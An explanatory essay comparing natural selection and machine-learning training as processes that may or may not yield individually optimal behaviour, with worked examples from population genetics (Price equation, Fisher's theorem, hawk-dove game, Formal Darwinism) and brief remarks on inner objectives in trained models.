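# When selection or training fails to produce behaviour that is optimal for the individual system

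## What "optimal for the individual" means in evolution and machine learning

Natural selection and machine-learning training shape the behaviour of organisms and computer models by favouring some variants of a system over others according to a measure of success. The measure is reproduction in natural selection and a score chosen by developers in training. Both are *outer processes*, and the measure each uses is its *outer objective*.

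Selection and training often produce behaviour that looks expertly designed, but sometimes the behaviour looks like a mistake. For example, a robin feeds a cuckoo chick, and most honeybee workers never reproduce. Whether such a case is a real failure depends on what would have been best for the individual, meaning the single organism, the single trained model or one running copy of it. That in turn depends on the measure of success and on the alternatives the individual had.

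### The two outer processes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring, and alleles are different versions of the same gene. An organism's phenotype is its observable form and behaviour, which its genes and environment produce together. Stevens, in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making*, defines fitness as an individual's expected number of descendants. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in a heritable trait and the difference affects their fitness.

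A simple case is Darwin's example of insects on small oceanic islands, where winds can carry a flying insect out to sea. If an allele shortens the wings, and its bearers stay ashore and leave more young, the allele will be more common in the next generation. *Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter of Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype*, cites the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's calculation that an advantage of only one in a thousand could carry a rare mutation through a whole population in a few thousand generations.

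A machine-learning model is a program whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Its loss is a number that measures how bad its output is. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then makes those changes. Suppose a model predicts the price of a bag of apples by multiplying the bag's mass in kilograms by a single weight, *w*. A two-kilogram bag costs 6 dollars and *w* starts at 1, so the model predicts 2 dollars. If the loss is the squared error, it is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves *w* in the direction opposite to the slope, by a fraction of the slope's size. If that fraction is one-twentieth, *w* rises to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 dollars and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3, the true price per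 kilogram.

Some models choose actions, and developers score those actions with a reward, a number that is higher for better results. A model's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. For example, a program might start by pressing two buttons equally often, when only the left one earns a point. Training raises the probability of actions that earned more than average, so the policy soon becomes to press left nearly every time.

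### Three yardsticks and a worker bee

Honeybee workers cannot mate, and according to *Towards a molecular definition of worker sterility* they almost never activate their ovaries while their queen is present. Whether this is optimal for the worker depends on how we measure optimality.

One way to judge what is optimal for an individual is by its own expected score on the outer objective, which for a bee is the number of her own offspring. A worker that never lays scores zero, even though workers can usually still lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. *Segmentation of the subcuticular fat body in Apis mellifera females* describes "rebel" workers with high reproductive potential that appear after the old queen leaves with a swarm. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps whose workers have functional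 ovaries. In 72% of the species, workers produced fewer than a tenth of the males. By her own offspring count, a worker that never lays seems to do badly, but she loses fewer offspring than it might appear, because in many species other workers destroy the eggs that workers lay.

A second standard is the individual's *inner objective*, the goal, drive or reward signal on which it acts. For a foraging bee, this includes food wanting, which *A lnc6100-Mediated ceRNA Network Regulates Dopamine-Dependent Food Wanting in Honeybees* defines as the internal state that drives an animal to seek food. A worker can fully satisfy that drive without laying an egg. Such drives still usually serve reproduction. Stevens points out that food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain tend to raise fitness, so an animal that learns to repeat rewarded behaviour will generally do well.

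A reward signal can steer an animal towards food that has no evident benefit and carries some danger. In *Blocking Honeybee Preference for Neonicotinoids by Interfering With Dopamine Signaling*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) offered caged bees plain sugar solution and solutions laced with the insecticide thiamethoxam, and the bees took more of the laced food. Single bees given a choice of two feeders visited both equally often, which suggests that they could not detect the insecticide beforehand, but they fed for longer at the laced one. Brain levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, rose while the bees fed, and a drug that blocks dopamine receptors weakened the preference. Survival did not measurably fall at the doses the bees preferred, but it did fall after ten days on doses higher than those in the preference tests.

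The third measure is *lineage growth*, the long-run growth rate of all copies or descendants of one type. Sterility can increase lineage growth, because an allele that makes some of its bearers sterile helpers can still spread if their help raises the reproduction of relatives that carry the same allele without expressing it. Hammond and Keller add that workers might benefit the lineage by not competing to lay eggs, since those that compete spend less time foraging and rearing brood. But sterility does not always help. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* considers a sterility allele that also makes its bearers worse at their work, which harms their relatives too.

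The same three scores apply to a trained model: its expected loss or reward, how well it achieves its internal goal (if it has one), and how many copies and successors it has. A small, cheap model can score worse than a large one on every test and still run in far more copies.

### Optimal among which options?

An optimum is defined by a goal and a list of feasible options. In biology, Gardner (2019) argues that saying a trait has an optimum implies an agent whose goal the trait could serve better or worse. The biologist John Maynard Smith remarked that, with no limits on what is feasible, the best phenotype would live for ever and lay eggs at an infinite rate. The *individual optimum* is therefore the feasible behaviour with the highest expected score on a stated measure, and changing the list of feasible behaviours can change whether a given behaviour is optimal.

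Dawkins gives an example from his work with Jane Brockmann on digger wasps, whose females stock burrows with paralysed katydids (a kind of bush cricket) as food for their larvae. Sometimes two females unknowingly stock the same burrow, and they fight over it when they meet. The winner gains the whole store, so each should fight harder for a fuller burrow. In fact each wasp fought for a time proportional to the number of katydids she had brought herself, which resembles the human error of throwing good money after bad. If a wasp cannot count the katydids in a burrow and can only keep track of her own hunting, however, her own contribution is her best evidence of what the burrow holds. A game-theoretic model with that limit predicts roughly the behaviour observed. The wasp's strategy may therefore be close to the best available to an animal that cannot count, even though one that could count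 would do better.

Models have feasible sets too. If a model can only fit straight lines and the data lie on a curve, training can at most find the best-fitting straight line. The remaining error comes from that restriction, so it isn't evidence that training stopped early.

### Behaving as if

Behaviour is *as-if optimal* when it matches what a maximiser would do, whatever goes on inside the individual. Stevens uses the example of a chimpanzee fishing for termites with a twig. The longer she stays at one mound, the more slowly she catches termites, and in a classic model of foraging she does best to leave when her rate of intake drops below the average elsewhere. Selection may have given her species a rule of thumb that gets this roughly right, and nobody supposes that she calculates it. Real foragers stay longer in a patch when the next one is far away, as the model predicts, but the exact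 times often don't match until modellers add factors such as hunger and the risk of predators.

Saying that an individual has a goal makes a further claim about the mechanism behind its behaviour. Cosmides and Tooby (1987) argue in *From Evolution to Behavior* that selection cannot act on behaviour directly, only on the mechanisms that produce it. For example, a newborn herring gull pecks at the red dot on its parent's beak, which makes the parent regurgitate food. A rule linking red dots to pecking is enough to explain why the chick behaves as though it wants food.

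The difference shows when following the cue does not serve the purpose. In the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, the best ratio of sons to daughters depends on how many other females are laying in the same place. West, Dall and colleagues, in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century*, report that females judge this from the eggs they find and do not register the other females. The order in which females arrive and the speed at which they lay therefore distort the estimate. Similarly, fig wasps set the sex ratio less accurately in situations that their species seldom meets.

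Low loss likewise shows that a network behaves well on the data developers tested, but not whether anything inside the network represents a goal. Some trained systems may search for actions that score well on an objective of their own, and researchers call these systems mesa-optimisers.

### The phenotypic gambit and its critics

Biologists who study behaviour often begin by assuming that it is close to the individual optimum, then ask which costs, benefits and limits would make it so. They are betting that they can understand the evolution of a complex trait without knowing its genetics, a bet the biologist Alan Grafen named the *phenotypic gambit* in 1984. They make this bet because, as Birch notes in *Fitness maximization*, for most traits in most species nobody has the genetic data that would make it unnecessary.

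The approach has succeeded often enough that researchers still use it. West and colleagues credit it with explaining quantitatively why great tits lay eight or nine eggs and why male dung flies copulate for 36 minutes. The evidence for the underlying assumption is more mixed. Hadfield, Nutall and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the phenotypic gambit*, regarded it as validated for highly heritable traits such as body form, but still controversial for behaviour and life history, the traits at issue here. Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, showed that the way genes map onto phenotypes can change the course of evolution, even in the long term, in ways that a model of phenotypes alone would miss.

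The best-known attack came earlier, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1979). The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome on round arches has these spaces, but mosaics fill the ones in St Mark's so well that a visitor might think the architect made them for the mosaics. A trait can likewise have a use today that had nothing to do with its origin. The tiny arms of *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, may have been a by-product of the growth of its head and hind legs.

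They complained mainly that biologists divide an organism into traits and explain each one as optimal. If a trait falls short, they wrote, biologists call it a trade-off, and if one explanation fails, biologists supply another of the same kind. One of their examples was an experiment by David Barash, who placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and their own mates much less after laying. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. He had not ruled out that the males had learned to recognise the dummy, which he could have tested by showing it to some males for the first time after laying. When another team repeated the study on eastern bluebirds, the males did not attack their mates at all. That team suggested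 that replacement females were scarcer among eastern bluebirds, and declared both results consistent with evolutionary theory.

Maynard Smith replied, and Dawkins agrees, that testing an optimality model tests specific claims about constraints and heredity, not whether nature optimises in general. This is a fair account of good practice, but it concedes much of the objection, because optimality remains an assumption whatever the tests show. The explanation of the digger wasps' behaviour is better supported than that of the bluebirds' because there is separate evidence, from the same population, that the wasps cannot assess a burrow's contents. Birch seems right to conclude that the gambit is a good source of hypotheses, but that they do not amount to knowledge until someone has checked the genetics.

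### Dawkins's constraints on perfection

Dawkins, whom critics counted among the believers in adaptation, drew up his own list of reasons why an animal may fall short of perfection:

- **Time lags.** Selection shaped the animal under earlier conditions. A hedgehog still rolls into a ball in front of a car.
- **Historical constraints.** Every intermediate step has to be an improvement on the last. In the giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the larynx still runs down the neck and round the aorta, because each small lengthening of the detour cost less than a new route would have.
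- **Available genetic variation.** Breeders have changed the size, horns and milk yield of cattle, yet every attempt to breed cows that bear mostly heifers has failed, apparently for want of suitable variants.
- **Costs and materials.** What a bird spends on flight muscle it cannot spend on eggs.
- **Selection at another level.** An allele can spread because of its average effect over many bodies and still harm some of them. The sickle-cell allele protects people with one copy against malaria and causes anaemia in people with two.
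- **Unpredictable or hostile surroundings.** A monkey's rule about which branches are safe will sometimes fail, and now and then the branch is a python.

Dawkins suggests calling selection "meliorizing", because it favours the better of the existing variants, even when a worse one would lead to a greater gain later. Plain gradient descent has the same limitation, because it follows the slope at the current weights. But the genetic items on the list have no counterpart in a neural network, and the list has no separate entry for an individual that competently pursues an inner objective different from the outer one.

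A set of questions for both organisms and models has to allow for that case. The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make a later question pointless. For example, if the outer process never rewarded the individual's own success, there may be no failure for a genetic barrier to explain.

1. Which individual, which yardstick and which feasible options does the claim concern?
2. Does theory give any reason to expect this outer process to reach the individual optimum?
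3. Whose success does the outer process reward: the individual's, its genes', its group's or its developer's?
4. In an organism, does a genetic barrier keep selection from establishing the best trait?
5. Could this body plan or model architecture produce the best behaviour, and could this training method find it?
6. Does the individual now act in situations unlike those that shaped it?
7. Might an inner objective that differs from the outer one serve the outer objective better?
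8. Has the individual become an optimiser with an objective of its own?

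## What theory guarantees about selection and individual fitness

Biologists who adopt the phenotypic gambit treat organisms as if they maximised their fitness. Most population geneticists, who study how allele frequencies change, doubt that theory can justify this. Birch describes the split in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Both sides accept the central equations but disagree about what they imply for an individual organism.

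### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

- *z* is an individual's value for the trait, such as its height, or 1 if it carries a certain allele and 0 if it does not. *z̄* is the population average, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average over one generation.
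- *w* is the number of offspring the individual leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, the average of (*w* − *w̄*) × (*z* − *z̄*). It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.
- Δ*z* is the difference between an individual's offspring, on average, and the individual itself. E(*w* Δ*z*) is the average of *w* × Δ*z* over all the parents.

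The covariance measures selection, and the last term measures how far offspring differ from their parents.

In a hypothetical population of 100 asexual organisms that reproduce once and die, 50 are type A and leave three offspring each, and 50 are type B and leave one each, so *w̄* is 2. If *z* is 1 for an A and 0 for a B, *z̄* is the share of As, which starts at 0.5. An A is 1 above the average in offspring and 0.5 above it in *z*, and a B is below by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.5. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the last term is zero and Δ*z̄* is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. Counting the offspring directly gives the same change, because the As leave 150 and the Bs leave 50, which raises the share of As from 50% to 75%.

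If a fifth of the As' offspring mutate into Bs, Δ*z* is −0.2 for every A, the last term is 0.5 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.3, and the share of As rises only to 60%. If the As had started at 90%, the same mutation rate would have cut their share to 77%, and the average number of offspring would have fallen from 2.8 to about 2.5. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the equation to AI systems that design their successors, and it too can guarantee rising fitness only when mutation is very rare.

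The equation holds for any population because it follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance. For the same reason, it doesn't identify causes, as *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) notes. It also predicts only one generation ahead, because it gives the new average but not the new mix of genotypes needed to apply it again. Grafen acknowledges this limit in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (2008).

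### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The trait *z* in the Price equation can be fitness itself, which in the example without mutation is the number of offspring. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance (the average squared distance from the mean), which is 1 here. Mean fitness therefore rises by 1 ÷ 2, from 2 to 2.5. In the next generation the variance is 0.75 and the mean rises by 0.3, to 2.8. A variance cannot be negative, so the mean never falls, and it approaches 3 as the As take over. Selection thus leads to the best type present at the start, even if a better one was feasible.

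In 1930, the geneticist R. A. Fisher published a more general result, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared to the second law of thermodynamics. His theorem covers sexual organisms, whose offspring are not copies of either parent, so Fisher separated out the part of fitness due to single alleles.

Consider a gene with two alleles, A1 and A2, in a species whose members carry two copies of each gene. Fisher's method writes the fitness of an individual with alleles *i* and *j* as

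*w*ᵢⱼ = *β*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ + *ε*

Here *β*ᵢ is the average effect of allele *i*, and *ε* is whatever the two average effects leave unexplained. The average effects are the numbers that make the squares of *ε* as small as possible across the population. For discrete generations, the theorem says:

Δ_F *w̄* = *σ*²_A ÷ *w̄*

The additive genetic variance, *σ*²_A, is the variance of the fitted values *β*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ. The left-hand side, Δ_F *w̄*, is the change in mean fitness that would occur if the alleles changed in frequency but kept their present average effects. Fisher worked with continuous rates of growth, so his version has no *w̄* on the right-hand side.

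Grafen (2018) works through an example in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. At the start, 20% of individuals are A1A1, 40% are A1A2 and 40% are A2A2, and they leave 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 offspring respectively, for a mean of 1. On the best-fitting straight line, replacing an A2 with an A1 adds about 0.143 offspring. Selection raises the frequency of A1 from 40% to 44%, or 0.08 more copies per individual. Multiplying 0.143 by 0.08 gives Δ_F *w̄* = 0.0114, which equals the additive genetic variance divided by the mean.

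The actual change in mean fitness is different. It is 0.0074 if the organisms mate at random and 0.0220 if they self-fertilise. The mating pattern matters because a second copy of A1 adds more offspring than the first, so mean fitness depends on how often two copies occur in the same individual. Self-fertilisation produces more A1A1 individuals than random mating, which at first separates some of the paired copies.

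In 1972 Price proposed the modern reading of Fisher's fundamental theorem, on which it is exactly true of a partial change in mean fitness. This partial change excludes the consequences of changes in alleles' average effects, which usually shift as allele frequencies shift. For decades geneticists had read the theorem as a claim about the total change, and on that reading it is false. The partial change is useful partly because we can calculate it without knowing the mating system, a point Birch credits to the geneticist Warren Ewens. In Grafen's example it is 0.0114 under both mating systems.

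### Four claims about maximisation

"Selection maximises fitness" can be a claim about the population's average or about each organism. It can also describe where a population comes to rest or the direction in which it moves. Birch separates the four resulting claims:

| Label | Claim | Contradicted by |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. | Moran's two-gene model; the hawk-dove game; evolutionary branching points |
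| MAX-B | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes mean fitness up. | Moran's two-gene model; the hawk-dove game |
| MAX-C | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximises its own fitness. | Heterozygote advantage, as in sickle-cell anaemia |
| MAX-D | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards the point where every organism has its best feasible phenotype. | Heterozygote advantage; rock-paper-scissors cycles |

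The two claims about mean fitness hold in one classic set of models, where a single gene affects only survival, mating is random, and the fitness of each genotype doesn't depend on how common it is. They can fail if any of these conditions is relaxed. Pollak (1978), in *With Selection for Fecundity the Mean Fitness Does Not Necessarily Increase*, kept the assumptions of one gene and random mating but let the number of offspring depend on the combination of the parents' genotypes. Mean fecundity could then fall from one generation to the next, and in one example it oscillated.

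Even when the classic conditions hold, selection can maximize a population's mean fitness without maximizing the fitness of each member. The sickle-cell allele settles at an intermediate frequency because people with one copy do best, and at that frequency mean fitness is as high as it can be with the available alleles. But parents with one copy each can still have children with two copies or none, who are less fit.

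### Moran's two genes

In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran studied a standard model with two genes, in which each genotype has a fixed fitness. The model has no mutation or chance, so only selection changes allele frequencies. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists what Moran proved: mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, populations generally come to rest at points that are not peaks or other stationary points of mean fitness, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

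A simplified case with one copy of each gene per organism shows how mean fitness can fall. Suppose alleles A and B make two halves of a protein that fit together, as do alleles a and b, but mixed pairs fit badly. AB organisms contribute three offspring each, ab organisms two, and Ab and aB organisms one. The population starts as half AB and half ab, so its initial mean fitness is 2.5.

After selection, 60% of the parental contributions come from AB organisms and 40% from ab organisms. If they cloned themselves, mean fitness would rise from 2.5 to 2.6, the increase predicted from the variance (0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.1). But they mate at random, and the two genes sit on different chromosomes, so an offspring may inherit one gene from each parent, which is called recombination. AB organisms mate with ab organisms in 48% of pairings (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and half of the offspring from these pairings inherit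 a mismatched pair of genes. The next generation is therefore 48% AB, 28% ab and 24% mismatched, and its mean fitness is (0.48 × 3) + (0.28 × 2) + (0.24 × 1) = 2.24.

Allele A rose from 50% to 60% because organisms with A did better than organisms without it. They did better because A occurred together with B. Selection depends on how an allele's current bearers fare, not on which alleles it will be combined with after the next round of mating.

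*Recombination* (2023) gives the general rule. Each generation, the frequency of a combination such as AB falls by *r* × *D*. *D* is the frequency of AB minus the frequency expected if A and B paired at random, here 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.24. The recombination rate, *r*, runs from 0 for genes that are always inherited together to 0.5 for genes on different chromosomes. With *r* at 0.5, AB falls by 0.12, from 60% to 48%. With *r* at 0, it would not fall at all. *Landscape construction in non-gradient dynamics* (2013) confirms that in a two-gene model, mean fitness works as a landscape for the population to climb until recombination is added.

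In this example the fall lasts one generation, after which AB organisms gradually take over. Other two-gene populations settle away from any peak in mean fitness, and *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) describes some that cycle indefinitely when selection and recombination are of similar strength. These outcomes require epistasis, meaning that one gene's effect on fitness depends on another. Without it, mean fitness in the standard two-gene model rises.

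The average value of a trait can move steadily towards its optimum even when mean fitness sometimes falls. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, showed this for a class of two-gene models in which selection favours an intermediate trait value.

### Hawks and doves

Mean fitness can also fall without recombination, if an organism's success depends on what others do. The standard example is the hawk-dove game. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 extra offspring. Hawks fight until one of them wins and the other suffers an injury that costs 4. Doves threaten but never fight, and retreat if attacked. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, and two doves have an even chance of getting the prize without a fight, so the average payoffs are:

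| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (2 − 4) ÷ 2 = −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |

If a share *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is −*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 − 3*h*, and a dove's is 1 − *h*. Hawks do better when *h* is below one half and doves do better when it is above, so selection takes the population to half hawks and half doves, where both average 0.5. The population's mean payoff is 1 − 2*h*², so it falls as hawks spread, from 1 when everyone is a dove to 0.5 when half are hawks.

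At that equilibrium no animal could gain by switching, because hawks and doves earn the same. Each is making a best response, the choice with the highest payoff given what the others do. When everyone does so, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Every animal would be better off if all played dove, but in a population of doves a single hawk earns 2 while the doves around it earn 1, so selection would make hawks spread. The game contradicts both claims about mean fitness, but it is consistent with each individual being at its optimum if the behaviour of the others is held fixed.

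The hawk-dove game also shows why the argument over Fisher's theorem matters. Suppose hawks and doves breed true, each animal has 5 offspring plus its payoff, and 10% of animals are hawks. Hawks then average 6.7 offspring and doves 5.9, with a mean of 5.98. The theorem's partial change is the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.0096. But when hawks rise to 11.2% of the population, the mean falls by 0.0051. This total is the sum of the partial change and a second change of about −0.0147, which occurs because both strategies earn less when there are more hawks.

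Birch argues that this drop is also an effect of selection, because selection made hawks more common. The positive part is therefore only part of what selection did, and the theorem doesn't show that selection pushes mean fitness up. Grafen replies that selection works without foresight. It acts on current differences in fitness, and any change in each genotype's fitness next year comes afterwards. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes Fisher's own division similarly, with selection changing gene frequencies and a changed context changing the average effects.

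Grafen's case is stronger for the changes that come from mating alone. If all genotypes had equal fitness, there would be no selection, but a switch to self-fertilisation could still change a population's average height by changing how alleles pair up. Such changes therefore cannot be part of selection, even when the trait is fitness. The hawk example is harder to dismiss, because hawks became common only through selection. Birch's argument is stronger if the question is whether selection makes a population more successful.

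But mean fitness may be the wrong measure of adaptation. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) assumes for simplicity that population size is constant. Each member then leaves one surviving offspring on average in every generation, so mean fitness never changes, however strong selection is. Grafen notes that adaptations would arise just as fast in such a population as in one free to grow.

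### Valleys and cycles

Frequency dependence can even lead a population to evolve towards a typical phenotype that is less fit than similar ones, and keep it there for a time. For example, when most of the seeds available to a bird population are medium-sized, selection at first favours medium beaks. Once nearly every bird has one, they compete fiercely for medium seeds, and birds with slightly smaller or larger beaks do better. The population has then evolved to a fitness minimum, called an evolutionary branching point, where it may split in two.

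Whether it counts as a stable equilibrium depends on the definition. It is stable in one standard sense, because populations that start nearby converge on it. But game theorists would usually call it unstable, because almost any slightly different mutant can invade. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that the converse can also happen, where a strategy resists every mutant once it is common but a population that starts elsewhere may never evolve towards it.

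Some populations keep cycling among strategies and get no closer to a lasting optimum, even though selection at each step favours whatever does best at that moment. Suppose strategy X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, as in rock-paper-scissors. When Y is common, X spreads, which lets Z spread, which lets Y return.

### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Grafen has tried to formalise the claim about individuals. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, he argues that the results about falling mean fitness don't address this claim, because biologists who call an animal's behaviour optimal are comparing the phenotypes open to that animal, not the possible gene frequencies of its population. His Formal Darwinism project therefore links the Price equation, which describes how gene frequencies change, to an optimisation programme, borrowed from economics, which specifies the feasible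 phenotypes and the quantity to maximise.

Two conditions connect them. There is *scope for selection* if some possible gene, whether or not it exists, would be expected to change in frequency. There is *potential for positive selection* if some feasible phenotype would spread if it appeared. In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002), Grafen proves four links. They are easiest to follow with a bird species in which laying eight eggs gives the most surviving young:

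1. If every bird lays eight, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
2. If every bird lays six, there is no scope, because the birds do equally well, but there is potential, because a bird that laid eight would do better.
3. If some lay six and some lay eight, there is scope, and each gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with the birds' success.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every bird lays eight.

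To prove the fourth link, we can give each bird a hypothetical genetic score equal to its number of young. By the Price equation, the average score will change unless the variance in the number of young is zero. So if no possible score changes on average, all the birds must be equally successful. If no feasible alternative would do better either, they must all be at the optimum.

The 2002 proofs assume that there is no mutation, that each of an individual's alleles has a fair chance of entering its eggs or sperm, and that all the genes involved follow the same pattern of inheritance. They also assume that every individual faces the same problem. Lightning may kill some and spare others, but the risk must be the same for all. An individual's success must not depend on what others do, which excludes the hawk-dove game. Grafen later allowed for social behaviour by using inclusive fitness in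 place of an individual's own offspring. Inclusive fitness adds the individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Birch judges that work on frequency dependence remains largely unfinished.

When conditions vary, fitness in Grafen's links is the individual's number of offspring divided by the population mean, averaged over the possible conditions. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the population averages four offspring in good years and one in bad years. An extra offspring in a bad year then adds four times as much to fitness as one in a good year. An animal that gave up two offspring in good years to gain one in bad years would have fewer offspring on average but higher fitness.

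### What the critics say

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show selection leads to optimal individuals. His main objection is that a population with neither scope nor potential for selection need not be at a stable equilibrium, and a population at a stable equilibrium may still have one or the other. The sickle-cell equilibrium is stable although a better phenotype is feasible. Conversely, if everyone carried exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele, all would have the best phenotype and there would be neither scope nor potential, but under random mating about half of their children would not have that phenotype. He adds that the links hold both in a rock-paper-scissors population and in one that steadily improves, so we cannot infer from them which is more common.

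Okasha and Paternotte make the related point that the links would still be true if genes blocked the best phenotype in almost every species, so the links cannot justify the everyday assumption that such obstacles are rare. If research that assumes optimality keeps making successful predictions, that success justifies the assumption, and the links add nothing to it. Okasha and Paternotte do see another use for the links, as conditions that any good definition of fitness should meet.

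In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar asks Grafen two questions. The first concerns frequency-dependent selection, which typically does not maximise mean fitness. Sarkar thinks it implausible that such selection maximises any quantity closely related to fitness either. The second is whether selection on inclusive fitness is still selection on individuals, as Grafen's project set out to show.

Birch describes a proposal by Andy Gardner and John Welch that partly answers the first question. It treats the current mix of behaviours as part of each individual's environment, so an individual can have an optimum, but the optimum moves as the mix changes. In the hawk-dove game, the best choice is hawk when 10% of animals are hawks and dove when 60% are. Lehmann and Rousset object that such a best response is not maximisation in Grafen's strict sense, which requires the maximised quantity to depend only on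 the individual's own phenotype. But the best response is still the useful standard for judging an individual's behaviour, because an animal cannot choose what its rivals do.

In 2008 Grafen wrote that the links do not establish when a population should be optimal, or even whether to expect it, though he thought they suggested that populations at equilibrium would often be close to optimal. In 2014 he made a stronger claim, quoted by Birch, of "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". The proofs support only the 2008 position. They show that, under their assumptions, one measure of fitness applies to every trait of an organism, so selection should tend to shape the heart, the liver and the brain as if they had a common goal.

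### What to assume and what to show

We can assume by default that a heritable trait will become more common in the next generation if its bearers leave more offspring than average, unless mutation or biased inheritance cancels the effect. In an asexual population with fixed fitnesses and very little mutation, we can also assume that the fittest type present will take over.

When a trait's success does not depend on what other members of the species do, a reasonable first hypothesis is that the trait is optimal for the individual. Lehmann and Rousset's examples include immune systems, spider webs and the ability to evade predators.

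To conclude that a particular behaviour is optimal for the individual, a researcher has to show more:

- **The alternatives were available.** The better phenotype must be feasible, and heritable variation must have given selection a chance to favour it.
- **Genetics did not block it.** The best phenotype must be able to breed true, or mutations must have had time to remove the obstacle, as the "streetcar theory" of evolution proposes.
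- **The comparison takes others into account.** If payoffs depend on other animals' behaviour, the standard is the best response to what they actually do.
- **The population had time to get there.** Selection must have favoured the same outcome for long enough, and the population must have been converging on it. Birch cites the biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who do not expect long-term optima in a newly colonised niche.

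Birch also suggests inferring the conditions for optimisation from its results. When measurements show that a trait is close to the best feasible value, as some are, this is evidence that those conditions held in the species' past. Researchers can then test for the conditions separately, for instance by studying how the species mates and how it inherits the trait.

A poor result for the population is weak evidence that its individual members are failing. In the hawk-dove game, every animal earns half of what it could, yet none is making a mistake. To show that an individual falls short, one has to identify a different behaviour that would have earned it more while the others behaved as they did.

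## Check whose success the outer process rewards

Selection or training can work as theory describes and still leave an individual below its own optimum, because the outer process may reward the success of something other than that individual. In nature, this can be an allele that many relatives share, or a lineage whose members all face the same weather. In machine learning, it can be a team of models that share a single reward.

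### Copies that share a risk

Suppose a lineage consists of many copies of one organism or program, and each copy must choose action A or B. In 80% of generations the environment rewards every copy that chooses A, and in the other 20% it rewards every copy that chooses B. No copy can tell in advance which action will be rewarded. A copy that takes the rewarded action leaves *m* copies of itself, and a copy that takes the other action leaves none. Each copy inherits *f*, the probability of choosing A.

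A single copy does best by always choosing A, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if all the copies do this, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards B. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) presents a model of selection that shows which behaviour does best under this kind of shared risk.

In a large lineage, a share *f* of the copies chooses A. The lineage therefore multiplies by *mf* in a generation that rewards A and by *m*(1 − *f*) in one that rewards B. Growth compounds, so the lineage's size after many generations depends on the product of these factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the average growth per generation is

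*G*(*f*) = log *m* + 0.8 log *f* + 0.2 log(1 − *f*)

The slope of *G* is 0.8 ÷ *f* − 0.2 ÷ (1 − *f*), which is zero when *f* is 0.8. So the lineage grows fastest when its copies choose A exactly as often as the environment rewards it, which is called probability matching. A copy that chooses this way succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The table shows the conflict when *m* is 2. The last column assumes a typical run of ten generations, eight of which reward A.

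| Share choosing A | A copy's chance of success | Long-run growth factor per generation | Size after ten generations, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 1.21 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 1.16 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The expected size of the lineage gives the opposite ranking. After ten generations, a lineage that always chooses A is on average about 110 times its original size, and a matching lineage only about 22 times. But the first average comes entirely from the 11% chance that all ten generations reward A and the lineage grows 1,024-fold; in the other 89% of cases, it is extinct.

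A short record can be just as misleading. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau, with a 75% chance of sunshine. Valley nests produce three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and plateau nests do the reverse. The simulation began with ten animals of each of five types, and each type had its own sequence of weather. By generation 13 there were 15.9 million animals of the type that always nested in the valley, and about 31,000 of the type that nested there 75% of the time. Then the always-valley type had its first rain and died out. By generation 25 the 75% type had grown to about 174 million.

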